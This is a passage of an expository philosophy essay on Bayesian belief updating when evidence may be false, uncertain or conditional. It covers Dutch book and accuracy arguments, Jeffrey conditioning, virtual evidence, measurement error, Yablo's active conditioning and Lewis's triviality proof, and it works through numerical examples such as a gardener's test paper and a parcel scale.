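*An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2022) proves a version of the theorem that allows for false evidence. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* sets out the bets, which differ from Lewis's only at the last step. The bookmaker makes the final offer whatever the parties have become certain of, and returns the money if the paper is not red. If the paper is red, the gardener again loses 0.20 on the soil and wins 0.10 on the colour. If it is not red, both bets on the soil lapse and the gardener loses 0.10 on the colour. The net loss is therefore 0.10 in all eight cases.

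A gardener who is certain that the paper is not red expects the final bet to lapse, so has no reason to accept or refuse it. The bookmaker can provide a reason by paying the gardener 0.01 to take each bet, and the gardener still faces a sure loss of 0.07.

The theorem covers people whose initial credences obey the probability axioms, who become certain of exactly one item on a list of exclusive possibilities, and who have a fixed plan for responding to each item. If the plan differs from conditionalization, a bookmaker who shares their certainty can guarantee them a loss, whichever item is true and whichever one they become certain of. The bookmaker cannot do this to people who plan to conditionalize. Rescorla has the bookmaker share their certainty because a bookmaker who knew which item was true could profit from better information, which would not show that they were irrational.

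The immunity is only against a sure loss. A gardener who has become certain that the paper is red will stake 1,000 to win a penny on it, and will lose the 1,000 if the assistant was wrong. The theorem also does not show that the gardener should have trusted the assistant. The proof does not use the assistant's error rate, so the result would be the same for an assistant who guessed the colour by tossing a coin.

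Pettigrew's more general argument helps to explain why truth is not needed. He starts from the principle that a person's current credences should be a weighted average of the credences they might have later. If they violate it, they are open to a sure loss, and other credences would be more accurate in total however things turn out. The gardener might become certain of red or certain of not red. Only the first outcome gives any credence to red, so its weight in the average must equal the current credence in red. For the same reason, the current credence in "red and acidic" must equal that weight times the later credence in "acidic". Dividing one by the other gives

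later credence in H = P(H and E) / P(E),

which is conditionalization. No step requires the paper to be red.

Pettigrew has no firm view on whether the principle is right in one kind of case. Suppose the evidence permits two sets of credences, and a person tends to hold the more extreme set in the evening and the milder one after a night's sleep. Under the principle, this predictable change is irrational, although each set is reasonable on its own.

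Allowing for false evidence also helps with an older objection to Lewis's argument. Van Fraassen used similar bets to defend a rule called Reflection, under which a person's credence in H should be r on the supposition that their future credence in H will be r. That is bad advice for someone who has just taken a drug that will make them confident they can fly. If bets like Lewis's supported such a rule, they would be a weak argument for conditionalization. Rescorla shows that van Fraassen's bets guarantee a loss only if the bookmaker can never be mistaken about the person's later credence. If the bookmaker can be mistaken, someone who conditionalizes can violate Reflection without facing a sure loss.

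Rescorla's theorem still requires the possible items of evidence to exclude one another. Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that theorems of this kind need this assumption. The assumption fails for a person who might learn either that it is raining or that it is raining and windy.

### The most accurate plan

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defend conditionalization as the plan that a person should expect to leave them with the most accurate credences. A plan U gives a set of credences, U(Eᵢ), for each item Eᵢ on the list. Its expected accuracy is the sum of

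P(w) · accuracy of U(Eᵢ) in world w

over every world, where Eᵢ is the item that is true in w. They measure accuracy in such a way that coherent credences always expect themselves to do best, as with the Brier score. Each item can then be considered separately, and among the worlds where Eᵢ is true, the best credences are the old ones given Eᵢ.

The formula pairs each world with the credences for the evidence item that is true there. This is correct only if the person will learn Eᵢ in exactly the worlds where Eᵢ is true. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, observes that Greaves and Wallace explicitly assume that the items exclude one another, but do not state that the person learns only truths, which their argument also requires.

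Schoenfield repairs the formula by sorting the worlds according to what the person learns in them. The rest of the proof then goes through, but the best plan on learning E is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned E. This gives the same answer as conditionalizing on E if the person is certain beforehand that they will learn E exactly when E is true. In the gardener's case it does not, and the expected Brier penalties for the credence in "acidic" show the difference:

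| Credence after "red" and after "not red" | Reports always right | One report in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.154 |
| 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.0964 | 0.1476 |

Moving to 0.9 is best if the assistant never makes mistakes, and moving to 0.82 is best if one report in ten is wrong. Ignoring the assistant is worse than either.

This is consistent with Rescorla's theorem, under which any plan other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss. The theorem concerns a gardener who has already become certain that the paper is red, for whom 0.9 is the only coherent credence in "acidic". The gardener who moves to 0.82 has a credence of only 0.9 that the paper is red, so both plans are coherent. Schoenfield's result favours 0.82 because it takes into account how often the gardener would be certain of something false.

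Schoenfield argues only that if rational plans are those with the highest expected accuracy, then a person who learns E must become certain of having learned it. She does not claim that people ought to follow the most accurate plan. Philosophers who think that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it may find this conclusion hard to accept. Aaron Bronfman suggests considering only plans that people can carry out, since someone might take in a fact without realising it. Schoenfield replies that this would no longer be a theory of ideal reasoning, and that ordinary conditionalization already demands more than real people can do, such as being certain of everything their evidence entails.

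### Can a falsehood be evidence?

Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. Nobody can know something false, so on this view evidence is never false. Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath, among others, allow that a false proposition can be part of someone's evidence.

Two gardeners each have a very reliable assistant who says that the paper is red. One assistant is right, and the other has made a rare mistake. On Williamson's view, the first gardener presumably knows that the paper is red and has that as evidence. The second has only weaker evidence, such as the fact that the assistant said so. The two gardeners should therefore have different credences, although neither can tell whether their own assistant is right. People who allow false evidence can say that both gardeners have the same evidence and that one was unlucky.

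Whether this counts against Williamson depends on what a theory of evidence is for. If its purpose is to identify what the facts available to a person support, it is reasonable for a mistake about the paper to make a difference. Rescorla emphasizes a different purpose, guiding people in revising their beliefs, and for that a rule that applies only when they have made no mistake is incomplete. Statisticians, economists and robot designers all conditionalize on measurements and observations that may be wrong, and they need a rule that covers those cases too.

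A referee suggested to Rescorla that a scientist who conditionalizes on a measurement only treats it as true for certain purposes, without being certain of it. Rescorla answers that there are still better and worse ways to reason from such an assumption, so scientists would need much the same rule. This seems right, so a supporter of Williamson can accept the theorem as an account of how to reason from assumptions while denying that a false assumption is evidence.

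In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla (2023) says that a person can know something without giving it a credence of 1, and doubts that rationality requires people to be certain of everything they know. If he is right, Williamson's view leaves open whether the gardener should give a credence of 1 even to true evidence.

### Certainty that later evidence cannot remove

Once a person has a credence of 1 in E, conditionalizing on further evidence F can never lower it, because rescaling leaves the credence of 0 in not-E unchanged. If F contradicts E, P(F) is also 0, so the formula requires dividing 0 by 0.

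Suppose the gardener asks two more assistants to look at the paper. They are as reliable as the first, their errors are independent, and both say that it is not red:

| Reports so far | Certain of red: credence in red | Certain of red: credence in acidic | Certain only of the reports: credence in red | Certain only of the reports: credence in acidic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "red" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
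| One "red", one "not red" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One "red", two "not red" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The gardener who became certain that the paper was red must conclude that both new assistants are mistaken, and would conclude the same about a thousand. Other kinds of evidence, such as a second chemical test, could still change this gardener's opinion about the soil, but not about the paper.

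A sensible gardener would go back to the credences from before the mistake and update them again without the bad evidence, but this isn't conditionalizing the current credences. Michael Titelbaum has developed a formal framework in which people can lose certainties, although according to Rescorla, Titelbaum admits that it does not fully analyse cases where new evidence removes an old certainty.

Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability offers another way to recover from a mistake, because it allows a person to conditionalize on evidence that had probability 0. Scientists often need to do this, since the probability that a distance is exactly 2.7 kilometres is usually 0. Rescorla has extended his theorems to this setting. But the person's ordinary credences no longer settle what the new ones should be, so the gardener would have to decide separately what to believe if an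 event with probability 0 happened. It may be simpler to avoid certainty about the paper from the start, which is the purpose of Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence.

### When free evidence does harm

The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known argument in 1967 for looking at evidence before making a decision. If the evidence costs nothing, a person who will conditionalize on it and then choose the best option can never expect to do worse by looking first. Write V(a | E) for the expected value of an option a given E. Someone who decides without looking has to choose one option for both cases, and can expect at most

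the highest value, over all options a, of P(E)·V(a | E) + P(not-E)·V(a | not-E).

Someone who looks first can choose the best option in each case separately. They can expect

P(E)·(highest V(a | E)) + P(not-E)·(highest V(a | not-E)).

This cannot be lower, because they could always choose the same option in both cases.

The second formula assumes that the person acts on E exactly when E is true. Suppose the gardener can buy a lime treatment that is worth 100 if the soil is acidic and nothing if it is not. At the prices below, it is not worth buying on a credence of 0.5, or after a report of "not red". After a report of "red", it has an expected worth of 82, but a gardener who is certain that the paper is red will value it at 90:

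| How the gardener uses the report | Expected gain if lime costs 70 | Expected gain if lime costs 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes certain of the colour reported | +6 | −1.50 |
| Conditionalizes on the report itself | +6 | 0 |

When lime costs 85, a gardener who treats the assistant's report as certain would do better not to ask. The report is "red" half of the time, and the gardener then buys lime at an expected loss of 3. A bet on the colour itself can do much more harm. If the bet wins 1 when the paper is red and loses 1,000 when it is not, its expected loss after a report of "red" is 99.10, but a gardener who is certain of the colour expects to win.

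Good's theorem still holds if the evidence is the assistant's report, because the gardener hears "red" exactly when the assistant says it. The theorem therefore gives people a reason to look at free evidence only if they allow for the ways it might mislead them.

### Do appearances restore true evidence?

A natural response is to always conditionalize on something less likely to be false than a claim about the colour of the paper. The gardener could use the assistant's report or, safer still, the experience of seeming to hear the assistant say "red". Perhaps nobody can be wrong about how things seem to them.

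Schoenfield tests this idea with a radio bulletin about rain in Singapore. It could be raining there without the listener learning it, so the listener may prefer to conditionalize on the fact that the radio reported rain. But static might keep the listener from learning that too. Conditionalizing on the listener's own experience does not entirely solve the problem, because the listener might hear the newsreader's British accent or slight stress on "raining" without noticing it. The proposition that describes the experience would then be true although the listener had not learned it. Conditionalizing on experience works only if people are certain beforehand that they will notice everything about their experience that they could learn, and that they will never directly learn about anything else. Schoenfield points out that small children seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts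 to think about their own experience.

People can also be wrong about their own minds. Rescorla describes a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident of it. People may misjudge their own experience of a sound or a colour less often, but a credence of 1 does not allow for even rare mistakes. Rescorla also objects that, outside parts of psychology, scientists conditionalize on instrument readings, fossil locations and rates of illness, not on how things seem to them.

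A scientist could reply that experiences come first and that instrument readings are conclusions drawn from them, but those conclusions depend on further assumptions. The gardener reached 0.82 by assuming that the assistant is wrong one time in ten. If the true figure is three in ten, the credence in "acidic" should be 0.7·0.9 + 0.3·0.1 = 0.66. A gardener who conditionalizes on the report may therefore be overconfident even if all the evidence is true.

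The retreat is still an improvement, because a mistake about the assistant is easier to correct than certainty in a false colour. The gardener can spread credence over several possible error rates, check some of the assistant's readings against the papers, and conditionalize on the results. This will move credence towards the error rates that fit the results best.

The retreat also has to stop at some proposition, and ordinary conditionalization gives that proposition a credence of 1, however many sources of error the gardener has already allowed for. Suppose the assistant reports by telephone, and the gardener mishears the colour one time in ten. The credence in "acidic" after seeming to hear "red" should then be 0.756. If the gardener may also misremember the call one time in ten, it falls to about 0.70. Real errors of hearing and memory are usually much rarer, so each further step would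 change the credence less than it does here.

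## How should beliefs change on uncertain or imprecise evidence?

A gardener who conditionalizes has to give some proposition a credence of 1, even if it only describes how the assistant's voice seemed to sound. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that doesn't require this. In his best-known example, quoted in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026), someone examines a piece of cloth by candlelight. The observer's credences that it is green, blue and violet change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively, so the observer has learned something without becoming certain of any colour.

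Jeffrey's rule works out what this change means for other beliefs. If E₁, E₂ and so on exclude one another and cover every possibility, then

new P(H) = new P(E₁)·old P(H | E₁) + new P(E₂)·old P(H | E₂) + …

Suppose the observer thinks the probability that the shop will sell the cloth tomorrow is 0.4 if the cloth is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Before looking, the observer had a credence in a sale of 0.3·0.4 + 0.3·0.4 + 0.4·0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards, that credence is 0.7·0.4 + 0.25·0.4 + 0.05·0.8 = 0.42. If the credence in one colour had risen to 1, the rule would have given the same result as ordinary conditionalization.

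Jeffrey gives up certainty about the evidence but keeps two-valued truth. In every world the cloth is exactly one of green, blue and violet, so the three credences add up to 1. A turquoise cloth would raise the same difficulties as Patchy. According to *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026), the standard formula assumes classical logic and Kolmogorov's axioms, but it has two generalizations for a logic in which a claim can be true, false, both or neither.

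### When conditional credences change

The probability axioms alone give a formula that differs from Jeffrey's rule only in using the new conditional credences instead of the old ones. Jeffrey's rule is therefore correct exactly when the observation leaves the conditional credences unchanged. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity.

He illustrates it with a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener knows the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, thinks them about equally likely, and on hearing the voice becomes 0.9 confident that it is Gielgud. The listener thought it likely that Olivier had loved Vivien Leigh and unlikely that Gielgud had, so the listener's credence that the reader loved her falls. Nothing about the voice bears on whether either man loved her, so rigidity holds.

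It fails in an example from Jeffrey's textbook chapter *Probability*. The green jelly beans in a bag are half lime and half mint. Someone pulls out a bean and sees that it is green, in a shade twice as common among mint beans as among lime ones. Their credence in mint should now be 2/3, but their old credence in mint given green was 1/2. Ordinary conditionalization on "the bean is green" would also wrongly give 1/2. Dividing the possibilities by shade instead of by colour would avoid the error.

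Jonathan Weisberg argues that rigidity also causes trouble when people later learn they were misled. Suppose the observer of the cloth learns that the light was tinted, which should lower their confidence that the cloth is green. Before the observer looked, the cloth's colour and the light's tint were independent, so the credence in tinted light was the same whether or not the cloth was green. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the colours, keeps those two conditional credences equal, so colour and tint remain independent, and learning about the tint cannot change the credence in green.

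Wolfgang Schwarz replies, in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, that the colours were the wrong possibilities to use. The observer needs finer ones, such as green cloth in white light or blue cloth in yellow light, and perhaps some about the state of their own eyes. This answers the objection but weakens the case for the rule, because Jeffrey's complaint about ordinary conditionalization was that people can rarely formulate a sentence that captures their evidence, and few people could list all these finer possibilities either. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) recommends using the rule more modestly, to update particular propositions without assuming that every credence is rigid.

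Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that people should minimize the inaccuracy of their credences. They find that Jeffrey's rule violates this norm unless rigidity is also assumed, and that without rigidity the norm requires a different rule.

### New credences or likelihood ratios

Suppose one glance at the cloth would leave the observer with a credence of 0.7 in green, and another would leave them with 0.5. Under Jeffrey's rule, the later glance overrides the earlier one, so the final credence depends on which came last. This seems wrong if the observer has the same total information either way. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) says the order matters because such evidence has meaning only relative to the observer's current beliefs. A glance that leaves them at 0.5 lowers their credence in green if it was 0.7 and raises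 it if it was 0.3.

Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that people should describe an experience by how strongly it favours each possibility over the others. In Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, which has the same effect, the observer updates as if they had learned a definite fact, and specifies only how likely that fact would be under each possibility. In the candlelight example, these likelihoods are in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3 for green, blue and violet. Multiplying the old credences by these numbers gives 16.8, 6 and 1.2, and dividing by their total, 24, gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

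The two descriptions lead to different advice for anyone who starts with other credences. Suppose a shopkeeper who is fairly sure that the cloth is violet has the same glimpse of it:

| Colour | Shopkeeper's old credence | After adopting the observer's new credences | After applying the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Violet | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

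Only the ratios preserve what the shopkeeper already knew about the stock. They also make the order of the glances irrelevant, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. As Schwarz explains, Carl Wagner proved that, under weak conditions, two Jeffrey updates on different sets of possibilities give the same result in either order only if each has the same likelihood ratios whether it comes first or second.

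*On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) shows that the two methods can produce the same changes, because anyone who knows the old credences can convert new credences into ratios and back. According to *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, Pearl's method has a further advantage. If the possible pieces of virtual evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, free uncertain evidence never has a negative expected value, as in Good's theorem.

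Ratios also have a problem, which Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980. Suppose a glimpse in dim light raises the observer's credence in green from 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. An identical glimpse a moment later should change almost nothing. But if it has the same ratio, it raises the credence to 0.64, and after ten such glimpses the credence is above 0.999.

### Where the new numbers come from

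Neither method explains which numbers are reasonable. Someone who looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will collapse can follow Jeffrey's rule perfectly from then on. Schwarz calls this the input problem, and doubts that it has a solution if people cannot describe their experiences exactly. A credence of 0.4 in green may come from an identical glimpse a moment ago or from something else. The right response to the next glimpse depends on where the credence came from, which cannot be determined from the credence alone.

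A common argument for Jeffrey's rule is that, when rigidity holds, people who depart from it are open to a sure loss. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, warns that even then, following the rule through a series of uncertain observations can foreseeably lead a person astray, although none of the observations is misleading.

For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads either 90 percent or 60 percent of the time, and an observer thinks these equally likely. The observer watches from a distance, and after each toss has a credence of 0.6 in heads. In fact every toss lands heads. After the first, the credence in the 90 percent hypothesis is 0.6·0.6 + 0.4·0.2 = 0.44, and with further tosses it falls towards 0. The observer is right each time to think heads more likely than tails, but began with a credence of 0.75 in heads, so moving to 0.6 counts as evidence for tails. One could object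 that such a glimpse is misleading after all, because a glimpse that favoured heads should have raised the credence above 0.75, as it would under Pearl's method.

### A scale that reads 2.0 kilograms

Measurements raise a different problem, because a person can be sure what an instrument displays without knowing the quantity it measures. Suppose that before someone weighs a parcel, their credences about its mass follow a bell curve centred on 2.5 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of their credence between 2 and 3 kilograms. A digital scale that rounds to the nearest tenth of a kilogram then reads 2.0.

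The sender could conditionalize on the claim that the parcel weighs exactly 2.0 kilograms, or on the claim that it weighs between 1.95 and 2.05. They could also conditionalize on the reading itself. That requires an error model, which states how likely the reading would be for each possible mass m. The new credence near m is then proportional to

(old credence near m) · P(the scale reads 2.0 | the mass is m).

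Suppose the scale's errors before rounding follow a bell curve centred on zero. A good scale has a standard deviation of 0.02 kilograms and a poor one 0.2:

| What the sender conditionalizes on | Average estimate (kg) | Credence that it is over 2.02 kg | Credence that it is over 2.1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| The mass is exactly 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The mass is between 1.95 and 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0 |
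| The reading, on a good scale | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.0005 |
| The reading, on a poor scale | 2.07 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The exact claim is almost certainly false. Like most exact measurements, it also had probability 0 beforehand, so the sender has to treat it as the limit of narrower and narrower intervals. Using it is still a harmless shortcut for someone who has a good scale and wants to know whether the parcel exceeds a 2.1-kilogram weight limit. All three methods nearly agree when the rounding and the scale's errors are small compared with both the spread of the old credences and the distance from the reading to any relevant weight limit.

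For a limit of 2.02 kilograms, the exact claim gives the wrong answer even with a good scale. With a poor scale, the interval fails too, because the true mass may well lie outside it. The old credences also matter more, raising the estimate from 2.00 towards 2.50 kilograms.

Even on a good scale, a second weighing can lead the two methods to different results. If it reads 2.1 kilograms, the sender who used intervals must combine "between 1.95 and 2.05" with "between 2.05 and 2.15", which leaves at most the single value 2.05. The sender who used the error model concludes that the mass is close to 2.05 kilograms, where the two readings are about equally likely.

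The error model can also be wrong. If a worn spring makes the poor scale always read 0.2 kilograms low, a sender who treats the errors as independent will be nearly certain of the wrong mass after a hundred readings of 2.0. This is the same mistake as counting the same glimpse of the cloth ten times. The sender can treat the error as another unknown, as with the gardener's assistant, and estimate it by weighing something of known mass.

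In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk and colleagues discuss a falling ball whose time is reported with a margin of error. They describe two ways to update, which match Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence (Pearl's method). Suppose the sender reads "2.0 ± 0.2" and takes 0.2 as a standard deviation. Under Jeffrey's rule, the sender adopts a bell curve centred on 2.0 as their new credences, which gives 0.31 that the parcel is over 2.1 kilograms. Under Pearl's method, they combine that curve with their old credences and get 0.43, slightly less than the 0.44 in the table, which also allows for rounding. Pearl's method is appropriate if the margin describes the scale's errors. Jeffrey's rule is better if the report is the final opinion of an expert who has already taken into account everything the sender knows.

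### How the evidence is true

Yablo argues that an update should depend on how the evidence is true, and not only on the fact that it is true. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone has bet that all three will land heads. The bettor then learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. The old credence in this was 3/4 and the old credence in three heads was 1/8, so conditionalization gives 1/6. Yablo thinks the right credence depends on how the bettor found out:

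| How the bettor finds out | Credence that Al's and Betty's coins both landed heads | Credence in three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign says that it is not the case that neither landed heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| The bettor sees one of the two coins land heads but cannot tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The bettor sees heads twice, perhaps on the same coin, and thinks each person's coin 3/4 likely to be among those seen | 3/4 | 3/8 |
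| The same, but with 4/5 in place of 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

Facts that make a sentence true are its truthmakers. Here they are the fact that Al's coin landed heads and the fact that Betty's did. Yablo's rule, active conditioning, averages over the truthmakers, or combinations of them, that the bettor might have encountered. If O is the event through which the bettor learned the evidence, then

new P(H) = the sum, over each possible ε, of new P(O presents exactly ε) · old P(H | O presents exactly ε).

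A bettor who sees one coin is equally likely to have seen Al's or Betty's. In either case, the other two coins have a 1/4 chance of both landing heads, so the formula gives ½·¼ + ½·¼ = ¼. The formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, but its possibilities are about what the bettor might have observed rather than what the world is like.

The rule also allows two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds to support different conclusions. Suppose a patient has a credence of 1/2 that an ankle is sprained and, independently, 1/2 that it is broken. A doctor says that it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditionalization leaves the credence in a break at 1/2. Yablo thinks it should rise, because the doctor may have noticed a break. If the patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to have had evidence of a sprain alone or of both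 injuries, the new credence is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4.

A Bayesian can answer that the patient and the bettor have left out part of their evidence. The bettor who sees the coin on the left land heads can conditionalize on exactly that and get 1/4. The patient can conditionalize on what the doctor said, which gives 3/4 if the doctor would be three times as likely to say it of a sprained and broken ankle as of one that was only sprained. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this approach, but considers it a just-so story in harder cases. The bettor who sees heads twice would need a proposition that describes both glimpses and the time between them, and an earlier opinion about how likely those glimpses would be if the coins were different.

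This objection has some force for the two glimpses but very little for the single coin. In all these examples, the evidence is either true or false. Yablo's proposal adds to what people should take from a true sentence, but it does not cover sentences that are only roughly true.

### Does a richer model make ordinary conditioning enough?

Jeffrey's broader position is radical probabilism, the view that rational learning does not have to rest on anything certain. In *Decision*, he describes walking on Broadway with his wife and gradually realising that the man shaking their hands was Mayor Dinkins of New York. There were police, cameramen and campaign badges, and by the end they had no doubt. But they had no sentences about their sensations from which to calculate that conclusion, and every clue they could have put into words was open to doubt. The people in uniform, for example, might have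 been actors.

Defenders of ordinary conditionalization can reproduce any such change by adding a proposition to the model. In the cloth example, let X be the proposition that the cloth looks just as it did, with probability 0.56 if the cloth is green, 0.20 if it is blue and 0.03 if it is violet. The old credence in X is then 0.3·0.56 + 0.3·0.20 + 0.4·0.03 = 0.24. Conditionalizing on X gives credences of 0.168/0.24 = 0.70 for green, 0.25 for blue and 0.05 for violet. The credence in a sale is again 0.42, as long as X is irrelevant to the sale once the colour is known, which is the same rigidity assumption as before.

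This shows that the mathematics does not require a new rule, but the observer might not have been able to use the old one, because they may have had no opinion about X until they saw the cloth. If someone builds a model afterwards to match the new credences, they cannot use it to check whether those credences were reasonable. This problem does not arise for a scale, because the manufacturer can measure its errors before anyone weighs a parcel.

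People can sometimes treat their own judgment in the same way. The listener who could not describe Gielgud's voice could take a test with a hundred recordings of each actor. If they answered "Gielgud" for ninety of Gielgud's and ten of Olivier's, they could conditionalize on their verdict about the next recording and reach the credence of 0.9 without describing the voice. They would still have to be certain what their verdict was, which Jeffrey would not require.

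## How should beliefs change on evidence that holds only under a condition?

Many reports depend on a background assumption. For example, a scale's error model applies only if the scale is working. Ordinary conditionalization can handle such an assumption, because it is one more thing to be uncertain about. In other cases the condition is part of what a person learns, as when a friend says "if it rains, they will cancel the match". Learning a conditional is harder to handle, because philosophers disagree about whether "if A then B" is true, false or neither when A is false.

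### Reports that depend on a background assumption

Suppose a fresh test paper turns red with probability 0.9 in acidic soil and 0.1 in other soil, but a stale one turns red in anything. The gardener has a credence of 0.5 that the soil is acidic and, independently, 0.8 that the paper is fresh. The paper turns red:

| World | Old credence | Probability of red | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh paper, acidic soil | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
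| Fresh paper, other soil | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Stale paper, acidic soil | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Stale paper, other soil | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |

The credence in acidic soil rises to 0.77, whereas a gardener who took freshness for granted would reach 0.90. The credence that the paper is fresh falls from 0.80 to 0.67, because stale papers turn red more often than fresh ones. The gardener can then dip another strip from the same packet in pure water. If the strip does not turn red, the packet is fresh and the credence in acidic soil rises to 0.90. If the strip turns red, the credence in acidic soil falls to 0.57.

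Each possible world includes both the state of the paper and the state of the soil, so the gardener doesn't need a special kind of truth that holds only relative to an assumption. This works because the paper may well be fresh. Someone who calculates with a frictionless surface, by contrast, already knows that the assumption is false.

Often nobody can list all the conditions. Fertiliser, dirty hands or something nobody has thought of could also spoil the test, and people cover such cases with the phrase "other things being equal". The gardener can add a catch-all proposition that something interferes with the test, but may have no idea how likely a red paper would be if something did. If the credence in interference is 0.1, whatever the soil, this ignorance matters little, because the credence in acidic soil after a red result must lie between 0.81 and 0.91. If the credence in interference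 is 0.5, the credence in acidic soil could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

The catch-all "something interferes" must also mean more than that the paper shows the wrong colour. Otherwise, "the paper is right, other things being equal" is true of every test paper, however bad. A gardener who has compared past strips with laboratory results can at least estimate how often something goes wrong, without knowing what the cause was.

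### Bets that are called off

In classical logic, the material conditional "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Its probability is a poor guide to how confident people should be in an "if" statement. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of sunshine, and Mary goes for a walk on one sunny day in five. The material conditional "if the sun is shining, Mary will go for a walk" then has probability 1 − 0.1·0.8 = 0.92, mostly because the sun probably won't shine. A credence of 0.2 seems much more reasonable.

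De Finetti proposed a different treatment in 1936. As *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019) explains, he took from Ramsey the idea that to assert a conditional is to suppose A and make a claim about B. He compared this to a bet on B that the bettors call off if A is false. In the match example, a bettor who pays x for such a bet faces four cases:

| World | Credence | Amount returned | "If it rains, they will cancel the match" |
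|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | 0.30 | 1 | True |
| Rain, match played | 0.10 | 0 | False |
| Dry, match cancelled | 0.05 | x | Void |
| Dry, match played | 0.55 | x | Void |

The expected gain is 0.30·(1 − x) − 0.10·x, since the bettor neither wins nor loses on a dry day. It is zero when x = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. In general, the fair price is

P(A and B) / P(A),

which is the conditional probability P(B | A).

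A bettor with these credences who priced the conditional bet at 0.60 would be open to a Dutch book. They would sell that bet for 0.60, buy a bet on "rain and cancelled" for 0.30, and take 0.24 for a promise to pay 0.60 if it rains, losing 0.06 whatever happened. The definition of a sure loss needs a small change for a conditional bet on its own. Someone who pays 1.20 for a bet that returns at most 1 is making a mistake, but they don't lose in every case, because they get their money back if it stays dry. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) therefore tests coherence only in the cases where the bet stands.

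De Finetti gave the conditional the same three outcomes as the bet: true, false and void. Its probability is not an expected truth value of the kind that works for the half-true loading and its rivals. Counting void as 0, 1/2 or 1 gives the match conditional an average of 0.30, 0.60 or 0.90, and no fixed number gives the right answer for everyone's credences. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, leave the void worlds out of the average instead:

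P(conditional) = P(it is true) / (P(it is true) + P(it is false)).

*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) keeps all the worlds and gives void the value P(B | A). The average is then 0.30 + 0.60·0.75 = 0.75, as required. Égré and colleagues object that this makes a sentence's truth value depend on probability, when its probability should depend on when it is true. The objection seems right if truth values are meant to be ideal credences, since an all-knowing agent's credence should not depend on how likely somebody else thought rain was.

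### Lewis's triviality proof

All this is necessary because "if A then B" cannot, except in trivial cases, express an ordinary proposition that is true or false in each world and whose probability always equals P(B | A). David Lewis proved this in 1976, and *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis 1986) extended the result.

Write A → B for the supposed proposition. By the ordinary laws of probability,

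P(A → B) = P(A → B | B)·P(B) + P(A → B | not-B)·P(not-B).

If the probability of A → B equals the probability of B given A for every rational person, the equality must still hold after someone conditionalizes on B. That person is certain of B, and so certain of B given A, which makes P(A → B | B) equal to 1. Someone who conditionalizes on not-B gives B no credence given A, so P(A → B | not-B) is 0. Averaging these two values, weighted by P(B) and P(not-B), gives P(A → B) = P(B), and therefore P(B | A) = P(B). In the match example, the probability that the organisers cancel given rain, 0.75, would have to equal the overall probability that they cancel, 0.35. A proposition whose probability always equals the conditional probability could therefore exist only if rain made no difference to the probability that they cancel.

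The problem remains even if people never become certain of their evidence, because Lewis proved a similar result for people who update by Jeffrey's rule instead of conditionalizing. His proof assumes that an "if" sentence expresses the same proposition whatever a person's credences are. Robert Stalnaker and van Fraassen explored the alternative that the proposition changes with the credences, and Lewis accepts that his proof does not rule this out.

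The equation at the start of Lewis's proof fails for the three-valued conditional, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The conditional has probability 1 on the supposition that the match is cancelled and 0 on the supposition that it is played. Lewis's equation weights these values by 0.35 and 0.65, the probabilities of cancellation and play over all the worlds. But the conditional's own probability is calculated over only the rainy worlds, where the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

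### Do conditionals have truth values?

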